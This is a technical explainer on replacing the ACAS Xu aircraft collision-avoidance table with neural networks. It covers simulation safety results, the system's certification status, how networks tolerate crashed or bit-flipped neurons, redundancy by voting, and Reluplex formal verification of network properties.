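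Among states where the table's advice is to turn, the network gave the same turn in 72–74% when trained with the usual loss and in 90–94% when trained with the asymmetric loss.

If the network had been trained only to name the best advisory, the system could not average scores across uncertain states. The system also needs scores when several intruders are nearby. One method takes each advisory's worst score across all intruders and picks the advisory whose worst score is highest.

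### What a 2% disagreement means

The network's best advisory differed from the table's in 2.02% of the table's states, or about 2.4 million. The researchers counted these by checking every state in the grid rather than estimating from a sample.

This count of disagreements is not a failure rate. It gives every grid state equal weight, but some states occur far more often than others in real encounters. It also treats all disagreements alike. Advising a weak left turn instead of a strong one may do no harm, but advising a left turn instead of a right could turn the aircraft towards the intruder. And an aircraft in flight is almost never exactly on a grid point, so the count leaves out nearly all the states the system will encounter.

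The average also doesn't show where the network and the table disagree. In much of the table, no turn is needed, and these states are easy to copy. If they made up 90% of the table, a program that never advised a turn would agree with the table 90% of the time. The 90–94% agreement on turns means that the network gave a different advisory in 6–10% of the states where the table advises a turn, several times the overall disagreement rate.

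A more recent paper, *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026), reports a much wider gap. It tested five of the 45 networks that most researchers use as the reference version of this system. The networks matched the table in 92–99% of the states where the table gives "clear of conflict", but in only 57–70% of the states where it calls for a turn. Some of this mismatch may arise because the networks were probably trained on a different version of the table. The table used in this comparison has about 450 million states, while the one in the Stanford work has 120 million.

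Even where the network chooses the same best advisory as the table, it may rank the others differently. The 2016 paper reports that the network changed the best advisory in 2.07% of states but changed the order of at least two advisories in 37.94%. The asymmetric loss does little to keep the lower-ranked advisories in order. Their order matters when the system averages scores over uncertain states or combines them for several intruders, because an advisory that is second best in each state can then have the best overall score.

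### From one network to 45

The single network was about 50 times slower than looking up the table. One run took 0.6 milliseconds on a modern computer. The system updates its advice once a second, and each update may take hundreds of runs because the system may have to evaluate several possible states for each of up to 30 intruders. Running the network 500 times would take 0.3 seconds on a modern computer and much longer on old avionics.

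Julian and colleagues first tried pruning, which removes the connections that seem to matter least. They removed 2% of the connections at a time, starting with those whose weights were closest to zero, and retrained the network after each cut to adjust the remaining weights. Earlier research had removed 90% of the connections from image-recognition networks without loss, but this network tolerated less pruning. Removing 40% changed its advisories only slightly, but at 60% both the typical difference in scores and the share of changed advisories had doubled. At 80% the advisories changed drastically.

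The result is also relevant to whether a network could keep working if some of its parts failed. Pruning is much less disruptive than a hardware fault, because the researchers chose the least important connections and retrained the network afterwards. A fault can strike any connection, and the network can't be retrained in flight. The changes caused by pruning were scattered over the whole range of encounters, since a weight in an early layer affects everything after it.

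Pruning would not have made the network fast enough, so the researchers used 45 small networks instead, one for each combination of nine values of τ and five possible previous advisories. Each has six layers of 45 neurons and about 11,000 parameters. Only one network runs for each state, which made the system 3% faster than the table. Together, the 45 networks use about as much memory as the single large one.

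### What the simulations found

To measure safety, the researchers simulated encounters between two aircraft, with sensor noise, and counted near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten of these would be actual collisions.

The 2016 study compared the table with the single large network in 1.5 million encounters. The researchers then revised the table because it produced too many split advisories, in which an alert changes to "clear of conflict" in the middle of an encounter and then has to resume. The 2018 paper compared the revised table with three versions of the 45 networks in 10 million encounters.

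| System | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with reversed advice | Encounters with a split advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1.5 million encounters** | | | | |
| Original table | 1.546 | 55.5% | 0.74% | – |
| Single large network | 1.272 | 53.1% | 0.69% | – |
| **10 million encounters** | | | | |
| Revised table | 1.472 | 67.1% | 2.70% | 9.69% |
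| 45 networks, first version | 1.846 | 56.7% | 4.75% | 7.01% |
| 45 networks, penalty removed from training | 1.564 | 61.0% | 4.35% | 7.54% |
| 45 networks, final version | 1.451 | 65.1% | 3.14% | 8.01% |

In the first study, the network had 18% fewer near mid-air collisions and gave fewer alerts than the table it copied. One of the origami versions reached a similar collision rate, 1.296 per 10,000, but did so by alerting in 65% of encounters.

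In the second study's simulation, the first version of the 45 networks led to 25% more near mid-air collisions than the table. The researchers might not have noticed the problem without the simulation, because a plot of the networks' advisories looked very similar to a plot of the table's. They traced the problem to two features of the table.

One was a penalty that lowers the table's score for "clear of conflict" when an alert is already active and the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other if both flew straight on. The penalty keeps the alert from ending too soon. At the edge of the region where it applies, the score drops abruptly from about 0 to −15 or lower. A neural network's output is continuous, so it approximates such a sudden drop poorly, and fitting the drop made the scores elsewhere less accurate. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and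 added it back to the network's output with a short formula.

The other was a set of adjustments the system makes to the scores in flight, for example to discourage it from ending a strong turn too early. The asymmetric loss had widened the gap between the best advisory and the rest, so the adjustments often no longer changed which advisory the system chose. The solution was to apply the adjustments to the table first and train the networks to preserve the resulting choice.

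With both changes, the rate fell to 1.451 per 10,000, slightly below the table's 1.472. The final version also had fewer alerts and split advisories than the table, but it reversed its advice in 3.14% of encounters, compared with 2.70% for the table. Reversals undermine pilots' trust, and a change of direction can come too late to help.

The final networks appear to have been about as safe as the table in these tests, as the difference is too small to show that they were better. If all encounters counted equally, the rates would correspond to 1,472 near mid-air collisions for the table and 1,451 for the networks, and a gap of 21 could easily be chance. In the first study, the counts would be about 232 for the table and 191 for the networks, a gap that is less likely to be chance but still could be. These counts are rough because the simulations gave more weight to likelier encounters.

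These rates are per encounter, so they can't be compared directly with aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Suppose an aircraft had one such encounter every 10,000 hours, and one in ten near mid-air collisions were an actual collision. A rate of 1.451 per 10,000 encounters would then give about 1.5 collisions per billion flight hours. The table would have almost the same rate, so most of this risk would remain even if the network copied the table perfectly.

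The 2016 paper also notes that its set of encounters concentrates on near misses, and that the drop in alerts might not hold across a wider range of traffic. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) acknowledge that simulation can't cover every possible encounter. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found cases where following the networks' advice led to a near mid-air collision even under favourable assumptions.

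### How a copy can beat the original

The network could be safer than the table it copies because the table is only an approximation between its grid points. In the Stanford simulations, the table-based system used the scores of the nearest grid point. If the grid had points at 10,000 and 12,000 feet, an intruder 10,900 feet away would get the scores for 10,000, and one 11,100 feet away would get those for 12,000. The advice could change abruptly between the two, although the danger had hardly changed. The network's scores change gradually with distance, so its advice can switch at a more sensible point.

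In one simulated encounter, the network avoided a near mid-air collision by alerting seven seconds earlier than the table. In another, it avoided one by turning the aircraft in the opposite direction from the table. Julian and colleagues chose these examples to show the advantage of smooth scores, but the first version of the 45 networks shows that smooth scores don't guarantee better results.

The network's advantage might also have been smaller, or might have disappeared, if the table in these simulations had blended the scores of neighbouring grid points instead of using only the nearest. Katz and colleagues describe ACAS X as blending scores this way, which would smooth out the abrupt changes without a neural network.

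### Where ACAS Xu stands in 2026

ACAS Xu has been an industry standard since December 2020. The US version, RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020), is 1,935 pages long. Europe has its own version, EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standard (MOPS) for ACAS Xu* (2020). A standard alone doesn't authorize anyone to install the system. As of June 2026, the FAA had not yet issued the advisory circular that will cover ACAS Xu and expected to finish it in June 2028.

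The airliner version, ACAS Xa, is further along but also not in routine use. EASA says it is already an international standard, and the FAA expects to complete its circular on installing it in April 2027. According to an undated FAA presentation, no manufacturer had applied for certification under the agency's 2020 equipment order for ACAS Xa.

Both versions have flown in tests. NASA flew ACAS Xu on its unmanned aircraft Ikhana in 2014. ACAS Xa went through 279 scripted encounters in two main test campaigns, followed by nine months of flights across the United States. Ishara's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Pave the Way for Next Gen Collision Avoidance* (April 2026) describes further ACAS X flight tests on remotely piloted aircraft.

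The neural network remains a research prototype. Katz and colleagues, some of whom helped develop ACAS X, describe the standard system as a table and mention neural networks only in connection with recent research into compressing that table. In 2018 Julian and colleagues called the use of neural networks in safety-critical certified avionics "unprecedented".

The prototype is also much simpler than the system in the standard. Many researchers now work with an open-source version called HCAS, in which both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues used HCAS to test a network backed up by stored table entries. They calculate that each of the 40 HCAS networks covers 53,792 states, while a comparable part of the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion, and they warn that a production version of their system would be considerably larger.

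The need for a network is also less clear than it was in 2016. Boniol and colleagues used binary decision diagrams to compress the table without changing any advisory. Such a diagram reaches an advisory through a series of yes-or-no questions about the state, and it saves space by storing identical branches once. Each of their five tables shrank from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8, for a total of about 12 megabytes. The diagrams take up more space than the networks but are well under the 120-megabyte target, and they ran more than three times as fast on average on a desktop computer.

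However, the diagrams store only the winning advisory and not the scores, so they can handle only one intruder at a time. Adding the scores would make the diagrams much larger. The networks output scores, and in one simulation Julian and colleagues used those scores to guide ten aircraft past one another with at least 5,564 feet between them.

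## First view: the network must keep working when its own parts fail

Retraining can often restore a damaged neural network by adjusting the remaining weights to make up for the lost neurons. But a car on a motorway or an aircraft on a collision course can't wait for that. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, therefore asked how much damage a network can tolerate without retraining.

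The more parts a system has, the stronger the case for building in fault tolerance. *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve, 2015) gives the example of a supercomputer with 705,024 processor cores. Even if each core runs for an average of a million hours before it fails, one of them fails about every hour and a half.

Neuromorphic chips, which have a separate physical circuit for each neuron, could have the same problem within a single chip. They use very little power, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe their components as small and unreliable. If a chip had a million such circuits and each lasted a million hours on average, it would lose about one an hour. Nobody could replace the chip that often, so the network would have to work without the lost neurons.

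This kind of tolerance concerns only hardware. Kulakov and colleagues distinguish it from robustness to noisy inputs, such as images from a dirty camera, and a network can have one without the other.

### How many crashed neurons a network can tolerate

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui consider two ways a neuron can fail. A crashed neuron stops and outputs zero. A Byzantine neuron (a term from research on networks of computers) outputs arbitrary wrong values. Their simplest theorem covers crashes in a network with a single layer of neurons, each outputting a number between 0 and 1. The network multiplies each output by a weight and adds up the results to get its answer.

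Say the undamaged network's answer is never more than e′ away from the correct one, and the task allows an error of up to e. If w is the largest output weight, ignoring signs, the network tolerates any N crashed neurons as long as

N ≤ (e − e′) / w

With e = 0.05, e′ = 0.01 and w = 0.004, the limit is 0.04 / 0.004 = 10 neurons.

To prove this, note that a neuron outputs at most 1, so it contributes at most 0.004 to the answer, and ten crashes can change the answer by at most 0.04. The undamaged network was already up to 0.01 away from the correct answer, so the total error is at most 0.05, which the task allows.

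The bound is tight, meaning that no formula based on the same three quantities could safely allow more crashes. An eleventh crash could bring the error to 0.054, but only if all eleven neurons have the largest weight and output nearly 1 for the same input, and the network is already wrong by 0.01 in the same direction on that input. A particular network may have no such input. If one neuron has a weight of 0.004 and all the others have weights of 0.001, any 37 neurons can crash without the error exceeding 0.05.

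A network can tolerate failures if it is over-provisioned, meaning it has more neurons than the task needs. A network with only the minimum number of neurons for an error of e has none to spare if some fail. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui cite a result that this minimum grows roughly in proportion to 1/e, so reducing the error from 0.05 to 0.01 takes about five times as many neurons. A bigger network also needs more training data.

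Making the network bigger doesn't raise the share of neurons that can safely crash. A network with weights of at most 0.004 needs at least 250 neurons to output 1, and it tolerates ten crashes, or 4% of 250. With weights half that size, it needs at least 500 neurons and tolerates 20 crashes, also 4%. If every neuron has the same chance of failing, the bigger network also loses twice as many neurons on average.

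### How an error grows from layer to layer

Most networks have several layers, and a wrong value in an early layer affects all the later ones. How much the error grows depends on the number of neurons in each later layer, the size of their weights, and the Lipschitz constant K of the activation function. K is the function's steepest slope, so a change in a neuron's input changes its output by at most K times as much. K is 1 for the ReLU and 1/4 for the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps its output between 0 and 1.

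In a network with two layers of sigmoid neurons, a crash in one first-layer neuron can make its output wrong by up to 1. Each of the 250 neurons in the second layer multiplies that output by a weight of up to 0.1, so its sum is wrong by up to 0.1. The sigmoid reduces this error to at most 0.025. The network then multiplies each of the 250 errors by an output weight of up to 0.004 and adds them, for a total error of up to 0.025. One crash in the first layer can therefore use up more than half of the 0.04 margin, about six times as much as a crash in the second layer. With a K of 1, the error could reach 0.1, well beyond the margin.

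Each further layer can multiply the error again. If the error doubles at every layer, it grows about a thousandfold over ten layers. Some errors cancel because some weights are positive and others negative. El-Mhamdi and colleagues later called such worst-case bounds too pessimistic for random failures. A designer can slow the growth by choosing smaller weights or an activation function with a gentler slope, but El Mhamdi and Guerraoui note that the network may then need more neurons and take longer to train.

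### What one Byzantine neuron can do

Unlike a crashed neuron, which can only remove its own contribution, a Byzantine neuron can add any amount. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui prove that if signals can be any size, no network can tolerate even one Byzantine neuron. In the single-layer example, a neuron that outputs 1,000 instead of 1 shifts the answer by about 4, a hundred times the margin. Adding healthy neurons or shrinking the weights doesn't solve the problem, because a larger wrong value would do the same damage.

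El Mhamdi and Guerraoui avoid this problem by assuming that signals are limited in size, because a connection between brain cells can carry only so much charge. If no signal could differ from its correct value by more than 5, each Byzantine neuron would shift the answer by at most 0.02, and the network would tolerate two of them. Digital chips have no such useful limit, because one flipped bit can make a stored number enormous.

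ReLU networks are especially vulnerable because a ReLU's output has no upper limit. The 2017 theorems assume bounded activation functions, so they don't directly cover ReLU networks such as Stanford's. An engineer could adapt the proof for crashed neurons by using the largest output each neuron can reach on permitted inputs. This doesn't work for Byzantine neurons, because their outputs can be far outside that range.

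In *From Arithmetic to Logic*, Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that the ReLU passes on large positive errors at full size, while bounded activation functions limit their size. When they flipped random bits in the weights of small networks, the ReLU networks lost accuracy earliest, and networks with step functions, which have only two possible outputs, kept it longest.

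*Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025) gives error rates for the most damaging bit flip, in the top bit of a weight's exponent. More than 99.9% of the weights were smaller than 2 in size, so this bit was nearly always 0 and flipping it usually made the weight enormous. The error rate then averaged 35.45% with the ReLU activation function, compared with 17.85% and 15.02% with two bounded functions. The bounded functions couldn't prevent errors when the flip turned a weight between 1 and 2 into "not a number", a code for an invalid result.

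### Limits on activation values

Engineers can add upper limits to the values inside an existing network. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) describes a tool called Ranger that does this. Ranger runs the network on a fifth of its training data, records the largest value in each activation layer, and then caps the layer at that value. If the largest recorded value is 10, a faulty 1,000 becomes 10, which is still wrong but may do little harm. Ranger also caps some of the steps between activation layers, because faults can occur there too.

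Chen and colleagues flipped random bits during the calculations of eight networks, including a version of NVIDIA's steering network. They counted a fault as harmful if it moved the steering angle by more than a threshold, and they used four thresholds from 15 to 120 degrees. Averaged over the four thresholds, the caps reduced the share of harmful faults from 20.42% to 7.35% and increased the amount of calculation by less than 1%.

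Retraining the network to output degrees instead of radians and lowering the caps slightly worked better, and the share of harmful faults fell from 22.54% to 2.9%. But the lower caps also cut off some correct values, so the average steering error without faults rose from 2.65 to 2.88 degrees.

These figures are shares of the injected faults, not hourly failure rates. If 1,000 bit flips per billion hours reached the steering calculations, a 2.9% share would mean 29 wrong steering angles per billion hours. ISO 26262 allows 10 hardware failures per billion hours at its strictest level, though not every wrong steering angle would violate a safety goal. Chen and colleagues left out faults in the last layer, where caps don't help, and assumed that error-correcting codes protect the memory.

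Error-correcting codes store extra bits that allow the hardware to repair damaged numbers. GPUs, the graphics processors that run many large networks, have few extra bits for this. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) proposes using those bits to protect only the approximate size of each number. If a fault moves a number out of its range, the hardware replaces it with a representative value from the correct range. In the paper's tests, a single flipped bit in a critical position could badly damage a small language model. With the protection, the model still worked well when one bit in a million was wrong.

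The same study shows that an unprotected network may tolerate very few bit errors. An image-recognition network kept its accuracy when one bit in a billion was wrong. At one in 100 million, most runs were still reasonably accurate, but in some the accuracy fell almost to zero. That rate is about four wrong bits in the weights of a network with 25 million 16-bit weights. The language models lost accuracy at error rates a hundred to a thousand times lower than the image network did. Driving models that also generate text may share this weakness, although Ko and colleagues didn't test any.

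A cap also doesn't correct a wrong value within the normal range. Many networks on small computers use 8-bit integers, which already give each layer a lower and an upper limit. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) reports that in 91% of the activation layers tested, Ranger's limits were the same as these existing limits. Flipping a high-order bit in a bias pushed part of the layer to its limit on every input, and the cap left it there. In a car, a fault like this would affect every image until the computer reloaded the bias.

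Setting out-of-range values to zero in effect turns a Byzantine neuron into a crashed one, and it can be worse than capping them. When Chen and colleagues zeroed such values in an image-recognition network, the network got three of five images wrong.

### From the worst case to the likely case

The 2017 bound covers the worst combination of crashes, but random crashes would rarely hit the most important neurons at once. In 2019, El-Mhamdi and colleagues defined a network as (ε, δ)-fault tolerant if the probability that crashes raise its loss by ε or more is at most δ. In their model, each neuron crashes independently with a small probability p. One of their tests used ε = 0.009 and δ = 0.00001, which allows crashes to add 0.009 or more to the loss in at most one case in 100,000.

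If the crashes are permanent, each manufactured chip is a case, but if they come and go, each image may be one. NVIDIA's system processed 108,000 images an hour, so a δ of 0.00001 would then allow about one excessive error an hour.

Checking every combination of working and crashed neurons is impractical, because a network with 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, such combinations. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that even estimating the average error to within a fixed margin is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method that works for every network.

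Their proof relates the problem to a well-known puzzle, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to zero. For example, a network might output 1 if its inputs add up to zero and 0 otherwise. Given the list 3, −5, 2 and 8, which adds up to 8, it outputs 0. If the input neuron for the 8 crashes, the remaining numbers add up to zero and the output changes to 1. Leaving aside the case where every input crashes, the average error is above zero only if some of the numbers add up to zero. Anyone who could efficiently calculate the average error could therefore solve the puzzle.

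Good estimates may still be possible for particular kinds of network, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues look for such a kind. They first compare two extreme designs. In one, n neurons each output 1 and the network's answer is their average. In the other, the answer is the output of a single neuron and the rest are unused.

With n = 100 and p = 0.001, crashes lower the answer by 0.001 on average in both designs. But the variance, which measures how spread out the results are, is about p/n = 0.00001 for the averaging design and about p = 0.001 for the single-neuron design. If the vehicle can accept an answer that is up to 0.05 too low, the single-neuron design fails one time in a thousand. The averaging design fails only if at least six neurons crash, which has a probability of about one in a billion.

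El-Mhamdi and colleagues make three main assumptions to show that a real network behaves like the averaging design. They assume that the probability of a neuron crashing is at most about one in a thousand, that each layer has at least about 100 neurons, and that neighbouring neurons in a layer compute similar things. Developers can encourage this similarity during training by adding a penalty to the loss. They can then estimate the effect of crashes with a Taylor expansion, which uses the slope of a function to predict the result of a small change. The estimate takes about as long as running the network once.

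The method doesn't work for ReLU networks, including the Stanford ones, because the ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at an input of zero, so the slope on one side doesn't predict what happens on the other. The 45 small Stanford networks also have only about half as many neurons per layer as the method assumes.

A small numerical error can matter in collision avoidance because it can reverse the order of two close scores. To rule that out, each score's error would have to be less than half the gap between the best two scores, and in much of the table that gap is small.

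To make δ very small, El-Mhamdi and colleagues run several copies of the network and take the median, or middle value, of their outputs, because one wildly wrong copy can ruin an average but not a median. For example, outputs of 0.10, 0.11 and 500 have an average of about 167 but a median of 0.11. If each copy has a probability below one third of exceeding the allowed error, and the copies fail independently, the probability that the median exceeds it falls exponentially with the number of copies. In their test on handwritten digits, reaching a δ of 0.00001 took 20 copies.

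### Three copies and a vote

A more traditional approach is triple modular redundancy, in which three copies of a system run side by side and the majority decides. If each copy fails independently with probability q, the probability that at least two of the three fail is

P = 3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 3q² − 2q³

The first term covers the three possible pairs of failed copies, and q³ is the chance that all three fail. With q = 0.001, P is about 0.000003, or three in a million, compared with one in a thousand for a single copy. Voting also works for ReLU networks, and two working copies can outvote a copy with a Byzantine neuron as easily as one with a crashed neuron. However, the part that compares the outputs must be very reliable, because if it fails, the system could fail even when all three copies work.

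According to Chen and colleagues, triple redundancy requires 200% more computing. In their example, an object detector takes 25.5 milliseconds to process an image, and the car has about 33 milliseconds for each one. One processor couldn't run the detector three times in that time, so the car would need extra hardware.

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui object that replication requires the whole network to fit on one machine, which limits its size. Both of the 2016 systems are small enough to fit. Three copies of the single large Stanford network take up only 7.2 megabytes, and NVIDIA's network has fewer than half as many parameters. Tripling a driving model with several billion parameters would take much more memory.

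The voting formula assumes that the copies fail independently, but identical copies misjudge the same scenes, and voting cannot correct an error that every copy makes. If a shared misjudgement has a probability of 0.0001 and each copy's independent failure probability is 0.001, the total failure probability is about 0.000103. Voting removes nearly all the risk from independent failures, so most of the remaining risk comes from the shared misjudgement, and adding more copies would hardly help.

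Zhang and Li reviewed 83 papers from 2011 to 2018 on testing and verifying neural networks in safety-critical control software. None of them focused on defence against common cause failure, in which one cause disables several copies at once. If developers trained three different networks on the same recordings instead of copying one network, the three would probably still share many weaknesses.

### Does compression remove the tolerance?

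If fault tolerance comes from spare neurons, compressing a network to fit an aircraft's computer may remove that tolerance. The Stanford researchers found that pruning 80% of their network's connections drastically changed its advisories, even after retraining. This suggests that a heavily compressed network has little spare capacity to tolerate failures in flight, though the evidence comes from pruning rather than from a test with hardware faults.

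Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) tested this directly and found no clear effect. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, they pruned a small digit-recognition network by up to 80%, retrained it, and then set some of the remaining weights to zero at random. With 40% of those weights at zero, the average accuracy was 70% for the unpruned network, 94% after 40% pruning and 72% after 80% pruning. They did only five runs at each level, and the results varied widely, so the differences may be due to chance.

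The same researchers found that training a network to withstand deliberately altered images made it less tolerant of zeroed weights, so improving one kind of reliability can weaken another.

Earlier research is also divided. Kulakov and colleagues describe experiments in which pruning did not significantly reduce fault tolerance, although the experimenters warned that this was not always true. Kulakov and colleagues also cite an argument that neural networks use all their resources, so their redundancy is not idle capacity.

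Extra neurons can make a network less reliable when the faults are bit flips. Bacellar and colleagues flipped about one bit in 100,000 in networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. A network with 1,024 neurons in its middle layer lost nearly 40% of its accuracy, while one with 64 neurons was hardly affected. The larger network has 16 times as many weights, so it has about 16 times as many flips, and their errors can add up. Networks with at least 90% of their connections removed also did better than dense networks that took up the same amount of memory.

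Storing each weight in fewer bits, another form of compression, also made networks more tolerant of bit errors. In the same study, networks with 32-bit weights failed when about one bit in 100,000 was wrong. Networks with 1-bit weights, where a flipped bit can't produce an enormous number, remained usable up to about one wrong bit in 1,000.

Spare neurons can make up for one that outputs zero if training has spread the computation among them. They give little protection against a neuron that outputs an enormous wrong value, and their weights add memory where such a fault can occur.

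### Do neurons fail independently?

The one-in-a-billion result for the averaging design depends on the neurons crashing independently. If a single event with a probability of one in a million could stop all 100 neurons, the network would fail about a thousand times as often.

Assuming that neurons fail independently is a reasonable starting point for neuromorphic chips, where each neuron has its own circuit, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues chose their model to match these chips. But neither NVIDIA nor the Stanford researchers used them. Each circuit in a GPU calculates many neurons in turn, so one broken circuit can corrupt many outputs.

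Memory faults can also affect many values at once. Ko and colleagues describe how one defective circuit in GPU memory can corrupt 32 bits together. Bacellar and colleagues assume in their formulas that bits flip independently, but they acknowledge that related faults are more likely to distort a whole layer than the formulas predict.

NVIDIA's steering network reuses about 250,000 parameters across 27 million connections, so each stored parameter serves about 108 connections on average. A flipped bit in one parameter affects all of its connections at once, which is another reason that faults in the connections are not independent.

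Serious memory faults are common in large data centres. Ko and colleagues cite a 54-day training run by Meta on 16,384 GPUs, in which uncorrectable memory errors caused 72 interruptions. That is about 3,400 per billion GPU-hours, compared with ISO 26262's strictest limit of 10. The hardware detected these errors, and cars generally use other kinds of memory, so the figure doesn't predict how often a car would steer wrongly. But even when an error is detected, a moving car still needs something to steer it after the computer stops.

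The 2017 theorem also requires engineers to know e′, the undamaged network's largest error on any permitted input. For the collision-avoidance network, they can measure the error at each of the table's 120 million states, but not at every point between them. For a camera-based steering network, nobody has a complete description of the correct answers, so e′ is unknown.

The 2019 definition avoids this problem by counting only the extra loss caused by crashed neurons. A network that steers towards the kerb in fog therefore counts as perfectly fault tolerant if it steers the same way with ten neurons missing.

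## Second view: the network's behaviour must be proved

Simulations can't test every possible encounter. The Stanford researchers simulated 1.5 million, but each of the 45 small networks takes in five quantities that can vary continuously. An intruder can be 10,000.5 feet away as well as 10,000 or 10,001. A network could behave well at every tested point and badly somewhere in between, whereas a proof covers the whole range.

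Neural networks are better suited to proof than their reputation suggests, because a trained network is a fixed mathematical function built from multiplications, additions and ReLUs. A proof requires only this arithmetic, even if nobody can explain what a particular weight is for.

Before 2017, specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as one with a single layer of 10 to 20 neurons. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved properties of 45 ACAS Xu networks, each with six layers of 50 ReLU neurons. These networks became the usual reference version.

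### How Reluplex searches for a counterexample

An engineer first writes the property as limits on the network's inputs and outputs. One ACAS Xu property applies when the intruder is at least 55,948 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the aircraft flies at no less than 1,145 feet per second. Under those conditions, the score for "clear of conflict" must be at most 1,500. Reluplex then searches for a counterexample, an input within those limits that gives a score above 1,500. Finding one shows that the property is false, while ruling out every possibility proves it.

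Without the ReLUs, the search would be easy. Every constraint would be a weighted sum with limits, and the simplex method can find values that satisfy such constraints or show that none exist. It can't handle a ReLU directly because of the kink at zero, but a ReLU is linear on either side, where its input is positive (active) or negative (inactive). Once the solver has picked one of these cases for every ReLU, the simplex method works again. However, 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

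Reluplex avoids most of these combinations by delaying the choice between each ReLU's two cases. It treats a ReLU's input and output as separate variables, whose values may temporarily not match the ReLU function. Starting from trial values, it fixes one violated constraint at a time, though each fix may violate another. It splits the search into two cases only after repairing the same ReLU five times.

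Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two neurons. The first outputs ReLU(x), the second outputs ReLU(−x), and the network outputs their sum, y. They ask whether an input x between 0 and 1 can produce a y between 0.5 and 1.

| Correction | x | First ReLU (in, out) | Second ReLU (in, out) | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with zeros | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Raise y to its lower limit | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5 |
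| Make the two outputs add up to y | 0 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| Repair the first ReLU | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| Make x equal the first ReLU's input | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| Make the second ReLU's input equal −x | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, 0 | 0.5 |

Everything now agrees, so the answer is yes, with x = 0.5, and the solver never had to split.

To prove that something can't happen, a solver may have to split the problem into cases. Suppose an engineer wants to show that y never exceeds 1 when x lies between −1 and 1. The solver looks for a y of at least 1.1. Each ReLU can output up to 1, so these limits alone would allow a y of 2. The solver therefore considers two cases for the first ReLU. If it is active, x is positive, the second ReLU outputs zero, and y equals x, which is at most 1. If it is inactive, y equals −x, which is also at most 1. Both cases rule out a y above 1, which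 proves the property.

In this example, one split settled both ReLUs. Similarly, in the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the others. Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each, while none of the others solved more than three.

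That speed isn't guaranteed, because Katz and colleagues also prove that the general problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample takes only one run of the network, but finding one is NP-hard, like estimating the average error from crashed neurons. Their proof turns a famous logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle has a list of conditions, each of which holds if at least one of three statements is true, and it asks whether all the conditions can hold together. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a ReLU can check one condition:

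1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c))

For each condition, the network computes a value that equals 1 if any of the condition's three statements is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up these values, and the total equals the number of conditions only if all of them hold. Anyone who could always tell efficiently whether a network can reach a given output could therefore efficiently solve the puzzle of whether all the conditions can hold at once.

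### Ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some on nearly all the networks and others on just one. In these networks the best advisory has the lowest score, the reverse of the convention used so far, so the table below uses the words "best" and "worst". The times in the table are totals for the checks that finished.

| | Property | Networks tested | Result | Time |
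|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: "clear of conflict" is never the best | 42 | All proved | 7.8 hours |
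| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower: "clear of conflict" is never the best | 42 | All proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left: "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |
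| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advice weak right: strong left | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

Of the 171 checks, 130 ended in a proof, 36 ended in a counterexample and 5 timed out. The checks that finished took about ten days of computing.

The counterexample to property 8 confirmed a mismatch with the score table that had already shown up in simulations, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. They decided that the failures of property 2 were acceptable. All 36 networks in that test handle cases where the previous advisory was a turn, and they are strongly biased towards repeating it, even when the intruder is far away.

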